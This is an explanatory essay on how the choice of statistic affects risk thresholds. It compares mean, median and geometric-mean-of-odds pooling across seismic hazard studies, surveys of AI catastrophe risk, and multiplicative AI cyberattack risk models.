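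Suppose engineers must design a plant to withstand the level of shaking that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded in a year, and they have curves from three equally weighted models. The curves put that level at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. On each curve, doubling the level of shaking divides the yearly probability of exceeding it by four.

- The median curve gives 0.3 g.
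- Averaging the three levels of shaking gives 0.4 g.
- Averaging the three yearly probabilities at each level, and then finding where the average is one in 10,000, gives about 0.45 g.

An engineer who designs for 0.3 g accepts a mean yearly probability of 2.3 in 10,000, more than double the target. The second and third results can both be called "the mean", so a rule that specifies the mean can still be ambiguous. *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008) suggests that averaging the shaking levels may be more rational, given how engineers use the results in design. But a rule that limits the probability of a harm calls for averaging the probabilities.

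### Percentiles or the mean

Seismologists have disagreed over whether to report the percentiles of these curves or their mean. In 2005, Abrahamson and Bommer argued for percentiles, while McGuire, Cornell and Toro, and separately Musson, argued for the mean.

The case for percentiles starts from doubt that the branch weights are true probabilities. The average of the curves is a probability in the strict sense only if exactly one branch is right. Marzocchi and colleagues point out that no practitioner thinks any path through a logic tree is the true model of the Earth. They regard the tree as a convenient way to produce a range of reasonable models, and the percentiles as bounds on where the true long-run frequency of strong shaking probably lies.

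Scientists testing a hazard model against records of past shaking may therefore reject a reliable model if they compare only the mean with the records. In the example above, even if the 0.3 g model were exactly right, the mean would predict more than twice as many exceedances of that level as the records showed.

Marzocchi and colleagues would go further than reporting percentiles. They treat the curves as a sample from a wider distribution of expert opinion and infer that distribution statistically. If someone insists on a single figure, they consider the mean no more legitimate than the median or the mode. They take their definition of chance from Marzocchi and Jordan, who also describe ignorance about a frequency with a full distribution.

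Defenders of the mean have the decision-maker in mind. Besides the argument from probability in the previous section, *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* points out that the mean fits how safety goals and cost-benefit analyses already work. In *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, Musson (2012) answers the objection about the weights by arguing that the requirement that exactly one branch be true is a problem only for people who think a branch stands for a true model. Other defenders treat each weight as the probability that a branch is the model that should be used, rather than the true model.

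Much of this dispute arises because people need the estimates for different purposes. A seismologist testing a model should look at the whole distribution. A company deciding how strong to build a wall needs one curve, and the earlier argument for the mean still applies to it. The objection about missing branches is harder to answer. If the tree omits an undiscovered fault, the mean is too low, and quite possibly every percentile is too. A wide gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles shows how much the listed models disagree, not how much the list leaves out.

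### More detail, different percentiles

In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US National Research Council panel raised another difficulty with percentiles. It was reviewing guidelines by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which asked analysts to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty and to display the epistemic part in full. The panel replied that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model.

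Its example is a site in the eastern United States, where little is known about the faults. An analyst can treat earthquakes there as occurring at random across a region, or can model an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain position, length and state of stress. Because so little is known, the total uncertainty is about the same either way, and so is the mean curve. But much more of that uncertainty is classed as epistemic in the second model, so the percentile curves, including the median, change greatly.

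Suppose the first model gives a 0.1% yearly chance of damaging shaking. It has only one curve, so the mean, median and 95th percentile are all 0.1%. The second model, built without any new data, allows a 10% chance that an active fault lies nearby, which would make the yearly chance 0.91%, and a 90% chance that there is none, which would make it 0.01%. The mean is still 0.1%, but the median falls to 0.01% and the 95th percentile rises to 0.91%.

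The panel concluded that a decision based on percentile curves depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of how much epistemic uncertainty to build into the model. This is a serious problem for a threshold, because a developer could sometimes meet a limit on the median by making its risk model more elaborate, and would have a reason to keep the model crude if the limit were on the 95th percentile.

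In the panel's view, a decision should rest on the present mean alone only if little new information will arrive during the project's life. If later research might change the mean, the owner should allow for that in advance. Strengthening a finished plant because the estimated hazard has risen above a regulatory limit is very expensive, while a fall in the estimate saves the owner little. How far the mean might move depends on how much of the uncertainty research could resolve during the plant's life, regardless of how the analyst labels that uncertainty now.

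The panel suggested showing the mean curve that each expert would give, as a rough guide to how far the mean might move. A decision maker could then see how the choice would change if a different expert made it. Because each curve is a mean, it doesn't depend on where the analyst draws the line between chance and ignorance. The panel admitted that the method was imperfect, because it assumes that later evidence will prove one of the present experts right.

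### Thirty studies of critical sites

The SSHAC guidelines grew out of a case in which two teams' estimates had similar medians but very different means. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. The engineer Allin Cornell compared the results in 1992, as Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026) recount in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*. The median curves for a given site were broadly alike, but Livermore's percentiles were much more widely spread, so its mean hazard was significantly higher. Cornell proposed correcting studies with poorly constrained uncertainty by multiplying their median curve by the mean-to-median ratio from studies whose uncertainty was better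 constrained.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas collected thirty studies to find out how much uncertainty is normal. Twenty-nine concern nuclear facilities and one concerns an offshore oil platform. Each study had to be public, report the mean and at least two percentiles, and cover yearly probabilities between one in 475 and one in 100,000. Fourteen followed the SSHAC guidelines, which cover studies ranging from simple ones by a small team to complex ones in which several teams of experts interact.

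At the same yearly probability, the shaking on the mean curve was usually about 1.2 times the shaking on the median curve. Nearly all the ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5, with a few outliers two or three times higher than the rest. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the shaking was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, which corresponds to an error factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.7. Studies that followed the guidelines had no less uncertainty on average than the others, though their uncertainty varied less. The distributions tended to be wider for sites in geologically stable regions, where there are fewer earthquakes to learn from.

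The ratio of 1.2 compares levels of shaking, so it understates the difference in probability, which is what a probabilistic threshold limits. Raising the ratio to the power of the hazard curve's slope converts it to a ratio of probabilities. The slope lies between 1.5 and 3.5 in these studies (it was 2 in the earlier example, where doubling the shaking divided its probability by four), so the mean yearly probability is between 1.3 and 1.9 times the median. At a shaking ratio of 1.5 and the steepest slope, the mean is about four times the median. Even in this established field, the choice of statistic can decide whether a site close to its limit passes.

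Aldama-Bustos and Douglas warn against using the mean-to-median ratio to measure spread, because it depends more on how skewed the distribution is. At the Hanford site in Washington State, the ratio rises markedly for rarer earthquakes while the other measures of uncertainty stay nearly constant. This weakens Cornell's correction, which applies one site's ratio to another site.

When scientists study the same site again, the distribution usually narrows. At Yucca Mountain, though, a study published in 2001 gave a wider distribution than one published in 1996. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas think this is because the later study, which used the most demanding level of the SSHAC process, described the uncertainty more fully. A narrow distribution may therefore come from good data or from a team that overlooked some of the uncertainty, and readers can't tell which from the width alone.

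### What AI risk estimates lack

The seismologists disagreed about weights and statistics, but they were working with much the same physics. They can measure how fast a fault moves, so teams that disagree about models can still start from the same figure. The nearest significant fault to Yucca Mountain, for example, slips by about 0.02 millimetres a year, or 20 metres in a million years. The geological record also shows past events at a site, from which seismologists can work out how often such events happen. Analysts of AI risk have no comparable record and no agreed set of models from which to build a logic tree.

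The Yucca Mountain rule also came from agencies that would not have to comply with it. The academy recommended the mean, Congress had told EPA to follow the academy, a court showed that it would enforce that duty, and the NRC itself fixed one of the most speculative inputs. The Energy Department therefore couldn't choose a favourable statistic after seeing its results. An AI company that writes its own threshold without specifying the statistic can make that choice after seeing its results, even unintentionally.

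Finally, the thirty studies give seismologists a rough idea of how wide a distribution should be. The Livermore study of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia had a spread about double the average, so readers can see that it is unusual. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas caution that such a benchmark may tempt later teams to anchor on it. AI risk has no such benchmark. If one team reports an error factor of 3 and another reports 30, a regulator can't tell from past practice whether the first is overconfident or the second is underconfident.

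## Combining the probabilities of many experts

Analysts usually ask experts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of past ones and no agreed set of models for calculating it. The estimates often differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and analysts must combine them into a single figure before they can compare it with a threshold.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

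Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a catastrophe is either 0.1% or 10%, and finds the two equally likely. Her probability is then the mean, about 5%. If instead she is sure the chance is 0.1% and a colleague is equally sure it is 10%, a chart of the numbers looks the same, but neither of them believes 5%. No law of probability determines what a third person should conclude after hearing both. The right conclusion depends on whether the two have seen the same evidence, how good their past judgements have been, and whether they mean the same thing by a catastrophe. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suspects that imprecise terms explain some of the disagreement about AI catastrophes.

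Most surveys ask each person for one number, so the results show how much people disagree but not how sure each of them is. A researcher who answers 10% may be confident in that figure or may have averaged over possibilities from 0% to 50%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts divide their probability among levels of severity. According to IDM's trade-press article *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they put weight on the middle levels as well as on the catastrophic one, so individual experts were unsure how bad the harm would be. The experts also disagreed with one another. When they picked the three kinds of risk that worried them most, no kind appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

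### Five experts and a 5% limit

Suppose a rule forbids releasing an AI system if the chance that it will ever cause a catastrophe is above 5%. Five experts put that chance at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%.

The mean of their answers is 12.3% and the median is 1%. A third way to pool them is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The five odds multiply to

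0.001001 × 0.005025 × 0.0101 × 0.111 × 1 ≈ 5.6 × 10<sup>−9</sup>.

The fifth root of the product of the five odds is 0.0224, or a probability of 2.2%. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back. On the logarithmic scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 10%.

Only the mean is over the limit. But a small change to the panel can change that.

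| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five experts | 12.3% | 1% | 2.2% |
| Without the expert at 50% | 2.9% | 0.75% | 0.9% |
| Without the expert at 0.1% | 15.4% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| With a second expert at 50% | 18.6% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| With a sixth expert at one in a million | 10.3% | 0.75% | 0.4% |

The expert who gave 50% accounts for four-fifths of the mean, and without her estimate the system passes under every rule. The median is stable when many estimates lie close to the middle. Here there are none between 1% and 10%, so adding one high estimate or removing one low one is enough to push the median over the limit.

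The geometric mean of odds is the most sensitive to very low answers. The expert at one in a million cuts it by a factor of five, while the mean is almost the same whether that expert says one in a million or one in a thousand. An answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts answer. Seven participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise run by the Forecasting Research Institute, put the risk of human extinction from AI at exactly zero. To use the geometric mean, an analyst must drop such answers or replace them with a small number, and the result then depends on the number chosen.

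### The case for each rule

The best argument for the mean applies when exactly one expert is right and nobody can tell which. The law of total probability then gives the mean, as it did for the three risk models. *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts with such a case, where one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the person asking doesn't know whom to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

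The gap between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds grows as experts disagree more. Suppose one surveyor gives a house a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it one chance in a trillion. The geometric mean of odds is about one in a million, which seems low enough to sleep there. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which seems more reasonable because the first surveyor may well have seen a real problem.

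The arithmetic mean also gives the same total whether experts' estimates are averaged for a whole risk or for each part and then added. Suppose two experts each put the total risk of a catastrophe at 10.1%. One assigns 10% to a cyberattack and 0.1% to an engineered virus, the other does the reverse, and only one of the two can happen. The mean is 5.05% for each route, which adds up to 10.1%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1% for each route, or 2.1% in total, but it gives 10.1% if the experts' totals are pooled instead. A company using the geometric mean could therefore meet a 5% limit by pooling each route separately, even though it would exceed the limit if it pooled the totals.

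Supporters of the geometric mean reply that the mean throws away what confident sceptics know. If one expert says 10% and another, who has studied the system closely, says one in 1,000, the mean is 5.05%. If the second expert says one in 10,000, the mean is still 5.0%, whereas the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. (If the second expert really does know more, though, the natural remedy is to give her more weight, which any of the rules allows.)

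A more formal argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether experts pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose a safety test produces a result that all five experts consider four times as likely if the system will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies her odds by four. The geometric mean of the odds also rises fourfold, to a probability of 8.2%, in either order. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 36% if the experts pool first and 23% if they update first.

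Defenders of the mean answer that the test result should also change how much weight each expert gets. The expert at 50% thought an alarming result more likely than the others did, so Bayes' rule raises her weight from 20% to about 37%. With the new weights, the mean is 36% whether the averaging comes before or after the update. They argue that the geometric mean gives a consistent answer only by leaving out the evidence the result provides about the experts.

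The median takes less theory to justify, because it protects against typing errors, misread questions and people who answer strategically. Someone who wants a system blocked can answer 100% and move the mean of a five-person panel by up to 20 percentage points, but can move the median only if their honest answer was not already above it. The drawback is that the median does not reflect how high the high answers are.

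Some writers on forecasting use the mean to combine estimates from models whose assumptions exclude one another, and the geometric mean of odds to combine estimates from people who have each weighed all the evidence. AI risk panels have features of both cases. People who estimate the risk at 0.1% and at 50% have often read each other's arguments, yet they still differ as though they held incompatible theories of what AI will do. This disagreement is a reason to use the mean when setting a safety limit, since the alarmed minority may have the right theory. It also makes the choice of panel members as important as the choice of rule.

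The mean, the median and the geometric mean all give the wrong answer when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two experts start from a 10% risk, and each runs a different test whose result cuts the odds tenfold. Each expert now estimates 1.1%, so all three averages are also 1.1%. Someone who knew both results would cut the odds a hundredfold and estimate 0.11%.

Forecasters correct for this by extremising, which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one to move the estimate further from 50%. With a power of 1.5, the five experts' 2.2% becomes 0.33%, and with a power of 2.5 it becomes 0.0075%. If the drafter of a threshold allowed extremising without fixing the power, the choice between these two powers would change the estimate by a factor of more than 40.

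The correction also assumes that the answers rest on different evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers a survey question about AI catastrophe. He warns that their answers aren't independent judgements and probably reflect training data that includes published polls of experts. Human experts who read the same papers have a milder form of the same problem.

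### What forecasting contests can test

Once the outcomes are known, researchers can score each rule for combining forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared rules for combining forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions answered by 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the mean or the median, and extremising it (moving the result further from 50%) improved it again. On 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the mean's score from 0.138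 to 0.122, twice the gain from switching to the geometric mean. In 1978 David Seaver asked 11 groups of four people 100 general-knowledge questions and found little difference between the rules, but the answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules give nearly the same results.

This is decent evidence for ordinary questions. It is much weaker for a catastrophe limit, partly because the Metaculus data contain no forecast below 1%. We therefore can't use them to test whether a rule should treat 0.1% and 0.001% as very different answers, as the geometric mean does and the mean largely does not.

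The geometric mean may also have scored best because it produced lower probabilities, and Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that the events in question would happen. Lower probabilities would make the estimate worse if experts underestimate a new kind of risk. Extremising has a similar weakness. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a power chosen to fit the old questions would have made the probabilities too extreme on the new ones.

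Testing whether the mean or the geometric mean of odds is more accurate would take many comparable questions. If panels like the five experts answered 50 unrelated questions, the mean would predict about six events and the geometric mean of odds about one, and counting the events that happened would show which was closer. But nobody has 50 comparable AI catastrophes to ask about, and researchers can't score a forecast of extinction by 2100 for decades, or at all if extinction happens.

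### What AI researchers answer

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the group's autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

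AI Impacts published its current edition in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the same question. The mean would therefore exceed a 15% limit, but the median would not. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

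Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, adds that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1%. If the quartiles are 1%, 10% and 25%, the three less worried quarters of the sample contribute at most (1 + 10 + 25)/4 = 9 percentage points to the mean. The most worried quarter must contribute the rest, which is more than half of the mean, and their average answer must be at least 37%.

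Between the two editions the median doubled, while the mean rose by about two points. The doubling is easy to overinterpret because people like to answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. In the new edition only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so if one or two percent of them all had chosen 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. In 2023 the result also depended on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and for any wording where the share was 51%, the median was already at least 10%.

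AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got a 10% response rate. It kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts found its names.

### Superforecasters, sceptics and the concerned

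Other groups give very different numbers. According to Lohn, the median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The combined estimates of the tournament's experts and superforecasters ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even after analysts excluded estimates of zero.

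At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the discussion. Their mean answer was 50.5%, and their median was in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk* attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend. The estimates of a Harvard audience and a panel of superforecasters differ far more than the results of any two pooling rules applied to either group.

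Some of the gap arises because the surveys asked different questions. The tournament asked about extinction by 2100. AI Impacts also counted a permanent loss of human power and set no date, so its answers can't be converted into a yearly risk. The study of 272 experts used a much lower bar for catastrophe, where more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses was enough. IDM reports that those experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk a more than 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030.

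Wording can't explain all of the disagreement, though. The Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which forecasters sceptical of AI risk and forecasters concerned about it worked together to find out why they disagreed. Lohn gives the sceptics' estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe as 0.1% and the concerned group's as 25%, a 250-fold difference.

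If the two groups are the same size and each agrees internally, the mean is 12.6% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.8%. The median could be anything from 0.1% to 25%, and one extra person in either group would move it to that group's estimate. None of these pooled figures matches what anyone in the collaboration thought. A regulator who read only "12.6%" would also not know that finding out which group is right would either double the estimate, to 25%, or cut it more than a hundredfold, to 0.1%. Lohn would have experts state separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, so that the pooled figure doesn't hide how little evidence there is.

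A pooled figure also leaves out people who decline to give a number. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and other experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, three mathematics professors put it at 60% to 80% and others called it low. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that another group thought there was too little knowledge to make an estimate. No pooling rule can include that answer, though it bears directly on how much weight a threshold should give the other answers.

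The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panels mostly report medians. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number of authoritarian states among the world's largest economies to stay roughly the same. But experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040. These forecasts are compatible because a median forecast of a count stays at "no change" until change becomes more likely than not. A reader who saw only the median would therefore miss the one-in-four chance.

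### One survey, several headlines

Some news coverage of the 2023 AI Impacts survey reported its median as a mean. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* observes that the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That figure was the median, but IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called it the mean prediction, and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called it an average estimate. The actual mean was more than three times as high. Someone who compared the supposed mean with a 10% limit would have concluded that the risk was acceptable, even though the actual mean was well over the limit.

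The survey's abstract instead reported that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. That sounds more alarming than a 5% median, although both figures summarise the same set of questions. Coverage of the new edition has been more careful. Portfolio and the Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, both print the mean and the median.

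The word "average" can be ambiguous even in announcements by the people who run the surveys. *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in 2025, said that "the average expert" saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The 23% could be the mean of the experts' answers or the answer of a typical expert. One reader also objected that the summary didn't match the underlying report.

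Policy writers must also choose whose answers to report. Lohn's brief, written for a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites the tournament's estimate of a 0.38% risk of extinction from AI. IDM reports the institute's tournament estimate of the same risk as about 3%. Lohn probably used the superforecasters' figure, and IDM the subject experts'. Under a 1% limit, the risk from AI would be acceptable on Lohn's figure but not on IDM's.

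## Multiplying uncertain steps in a risk model

An analyst can break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them, instead of asking experts for the probability of the whole catastrophe. Single steps are easier to judge, and past incidents provide some evidence about many of them. But each estimate is uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much damage criminals would do with a new AI system. Her best guesses are that 100 ransomware groups would use it, each group would attack 20 targets a year, 1% of attacks would succeed, and each success would cost the victim $500,000. The system's capabilities affect the answer through these four factors. For instance, better phishing emails raise the success rate, and automation raises the number of attacks. The expected damage is

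100 × 20 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $10 million a year.

If the limit is $15 million a year, the system seems to pass.

### Four factors with an error factor of 3

Suppose that each factor is lognormal, with the analyst's guess as its median and an error factor of 3. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of independent normal variables is normal. The product is therefore lognormal, and its median is the product of the four medians, or $10 million. An analyst who multiplies her best guesses and compares the result with a limit is applying a median test, usually without saying so.

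The variances of the logarithms also add. Each factor has σ = ln 3/1.645 = 0.668, so the product of four factors has four times the variance and twice the σ, 1.336. The product's error factor is 3<sup>2</sup> = 9, and the lognormal formula gives a mean of exp(1.336²/2), or 2.4, times the median. The mean damage is $24 million and the 95th percentile is $90 million, so the system fails on both measures. The chance that the true expected damage is over $15 million is 38%.

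Multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives $810 million, which is far above the 95th percentile of the product. The true figure has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding $810 million, because several independent factors would have to be unusually high at once.

The verdict also depends on what the analyst means by a best guess. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cite research showing that experts tend to report the mode, the single most likely value, and warn that combining modes across experts and factors is statistically unsound. With an error factor of 3, the mode of a lognormal is 64% of its median, and multiplying four modes gives 17% of the product's median. If the analyst's four guesses were modes, the median damage would be $60 million, the mean would be $145 million, and there would be a 91% chance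 that the true figure is above her $10 million estimate.

Adding steps can widen the gap further. If nine independent factors each have an error factor of 3, their product has an error factor of 27 and a mean 7.4 times its median. Splitting a factor in two should, in principle, make each part easier to estimate and so narrow its range. But *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that experts who estimate narrow steps may each picture a different way of carrying out the attack, and that a detailed model inevitably misses some routes that an expert making a broader estimate would have allowed for.

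### When the factors rise and fall together

The calculation so far assumes that learning about one factor would not change the analyst's estimates of the others. That assumption is probably wrong here, since all four depend partly on how good the AI system is at hacking. If attacks succeed more often, more groups will want to attack.

If the logarithms of four factors all have the same pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the logarithm of their product is σ²(4 + 12ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of each factor's logarithm. The median of the product stays at $10 million for any ρ.

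| Correlation | Error factor of the product | Mean ÷ median | Mean damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2.4 | $24 million |
| 0.2 | 16 | 4.2 | $42 million |
| 0.5 | 32 | 9.3 | $93 million |
| 1 | 81 | 35 | $355 million |

The mean rises almost fifteenfold from the first row to the last, although the analyst's guess and error factor for each step stay the same. Correlations can also be negative, which narrows the spread. For example, groups that target bigger victims may cause more damage per success but succeed less often.

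Few analysts have data on these correlations. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* observes that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect dependence between events. In its phishing example, attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so an analyst who treats the 101st attempt as independent of the earlier ones will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

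### Why probabilities need a cap

The lognormal distribution has no upper limit, which hardly affected the small yearly risks discussed earlier but distorts the probability of a single step. If a step has a median probability of 50% and an error factor of 3, its 95th percentile is 150%, and 15% of the distribution lies above 100%. Counting those values as 100% lowers the mean from 62% to 55%. Analysts usually avoid the problem by using a distribution that stays between 0% and 100%, such as the beta distribution.

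The 100% cap on each step's probability matters most when the steps are likely. Six steps with a 76% chance each have a combined chance of about 19%. If one of them turns out to be certain, the product rises by a third, to 25%. If one turns out to have a 5% chance, the product falls by a factor of 15, to 1.3%. Errors in the two directions therefore don't cancel out, and a long chain of likely but uncertain steps often has a very low product.

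### From a survey of 42 people to 1.6%

In 2022 a health economist used this asymmetry to argue that people worried about AI were overestimating the risk. His essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds AI with human-level general abilities. The fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind.

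He adapted a six-step model that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. The steps include whether developers will have strong incentives to build AI systems that plan and act on their own, whether safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and whether a system that seeks power could take it from all of humanity. He asked readers of three online forums to estimate the probability of each step. Forty-two people replied, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying one pooled estimate for each step gave 18.7%.

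He then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The arithmetic mean was 9.6%. The geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which he took as his headline estimate of the risk. His headline figure and the median would both fall below a 5% risk limit, but the arithmetic mean would exceed it.

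A member of the fund's staff, writing in a personal capacity, objected that the probability of a catastrophe is the arithmetic mean over the possible worlds. He described a game that a player wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Someone who relied on the 9% figure would turn down a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, though it is worth $5 on average.

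This objection is correct, for the reason given earlier for single events. If the simulated products are possible worlds, as the economist described them, the probability of catastrophe is 9.6%. The drop from 18.7% probably came from the pooling rule. The economist had summarised the answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds, which tends to be higher than the arithmetic mean when most answers are above 50%. The simulation didn't cause the drop, because when a program draws each step independently, the average of the products equals the product of the average answers, apart from sampling error.

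He replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that arguing about averages missed his point that the distribution matters more than any summary of it. As an example, he noted that the average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but a shop that ordered trousers to fit that average would sell none.

The shape of his distribution is also open to doubt, because the program combined answers from different people. Suppose one respondent gives every step a 10% chance and another gives every step 99%. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If the program instead picks one of the two respondents at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%, and most of the simulated worlds mix two incompatible views of AI.

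The same thing happened in the survey, to a smaller degree. When the economist multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean was 17.3%, compared with 9.6% when the program mixed answers from different respondents (missing answers may explain part of the gap). He thought a factor of about two was tolerable when people disagree by orders of magnitude. It isn't tolerable if the limit is 10%, because mixing the answers then changes whether the system passes. If AI turns out to be more powerful than expected, it could be both harder to make safe and harder to contain, and keeping each person's answers together preserves that link. Mixing would make sense if the correlation came only from temperament, with optimists giving low answers to every question.

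As with the earthquake models, the shape of the distribution also depends on how much of the uncertainty the analyst treats as chance. A 10% risk might mean an even chance that the risk is 9.9% or 10.1%, or a 10% chance that it is 99.1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. A distribution is useful for planning if it separates out things that research could discover or that a decision maker can't control.

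The 1.6% therefore fails as an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The claim that the world is more likely than not to be low-risk is about the median, and it depends on the mixing and the number of steps. When the economist merged the six steps into four, very low risks became less common. His advice to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low is better supported, because a wide distribution makes that information valuable whichever average is used. He suggested first asking whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power, since the answers to that question did most to separate his high-risk worlds from his low-risk ones. That is a reasonable place to start, though the respondents' disagreement on the question doesn't show that research could settle it.

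### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published a more careful version of the multiplication in December 2025. It built nine risk models, for attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete several stages, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. For each stage, the researchers ask for the chance of success given that the previous stage has succeeded.

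They first estimate every factor assuming attackers get no useful help from AI, using incident data and a review by a cybersecurity specialist. To check the review, they gave one specialist a list of 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three false ones.

Next they ask how AI would change each factor, and tie the answer to performance on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An expert sees one task and answers a question such as: if this is the hardest task that an AI system can solve more than nine times out of ten, what is the chance that a criminal group using it could write the malware for this attack? For each factor and task, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best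 guess and a degree of confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then discuss their reasons in a session led by superforecasters and answer again.

This takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. It has ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each person had to give 50 sets of answers. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts.

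A program turns each answer into a distribution, using beta distributions for probabilities. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses a related distribution with minimum a, mode m and maximum b, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. For example, if the minimum number of groups is 50, the most likely number is 100 and the maximum is 600, the mean is 175. The program then draws a value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times.

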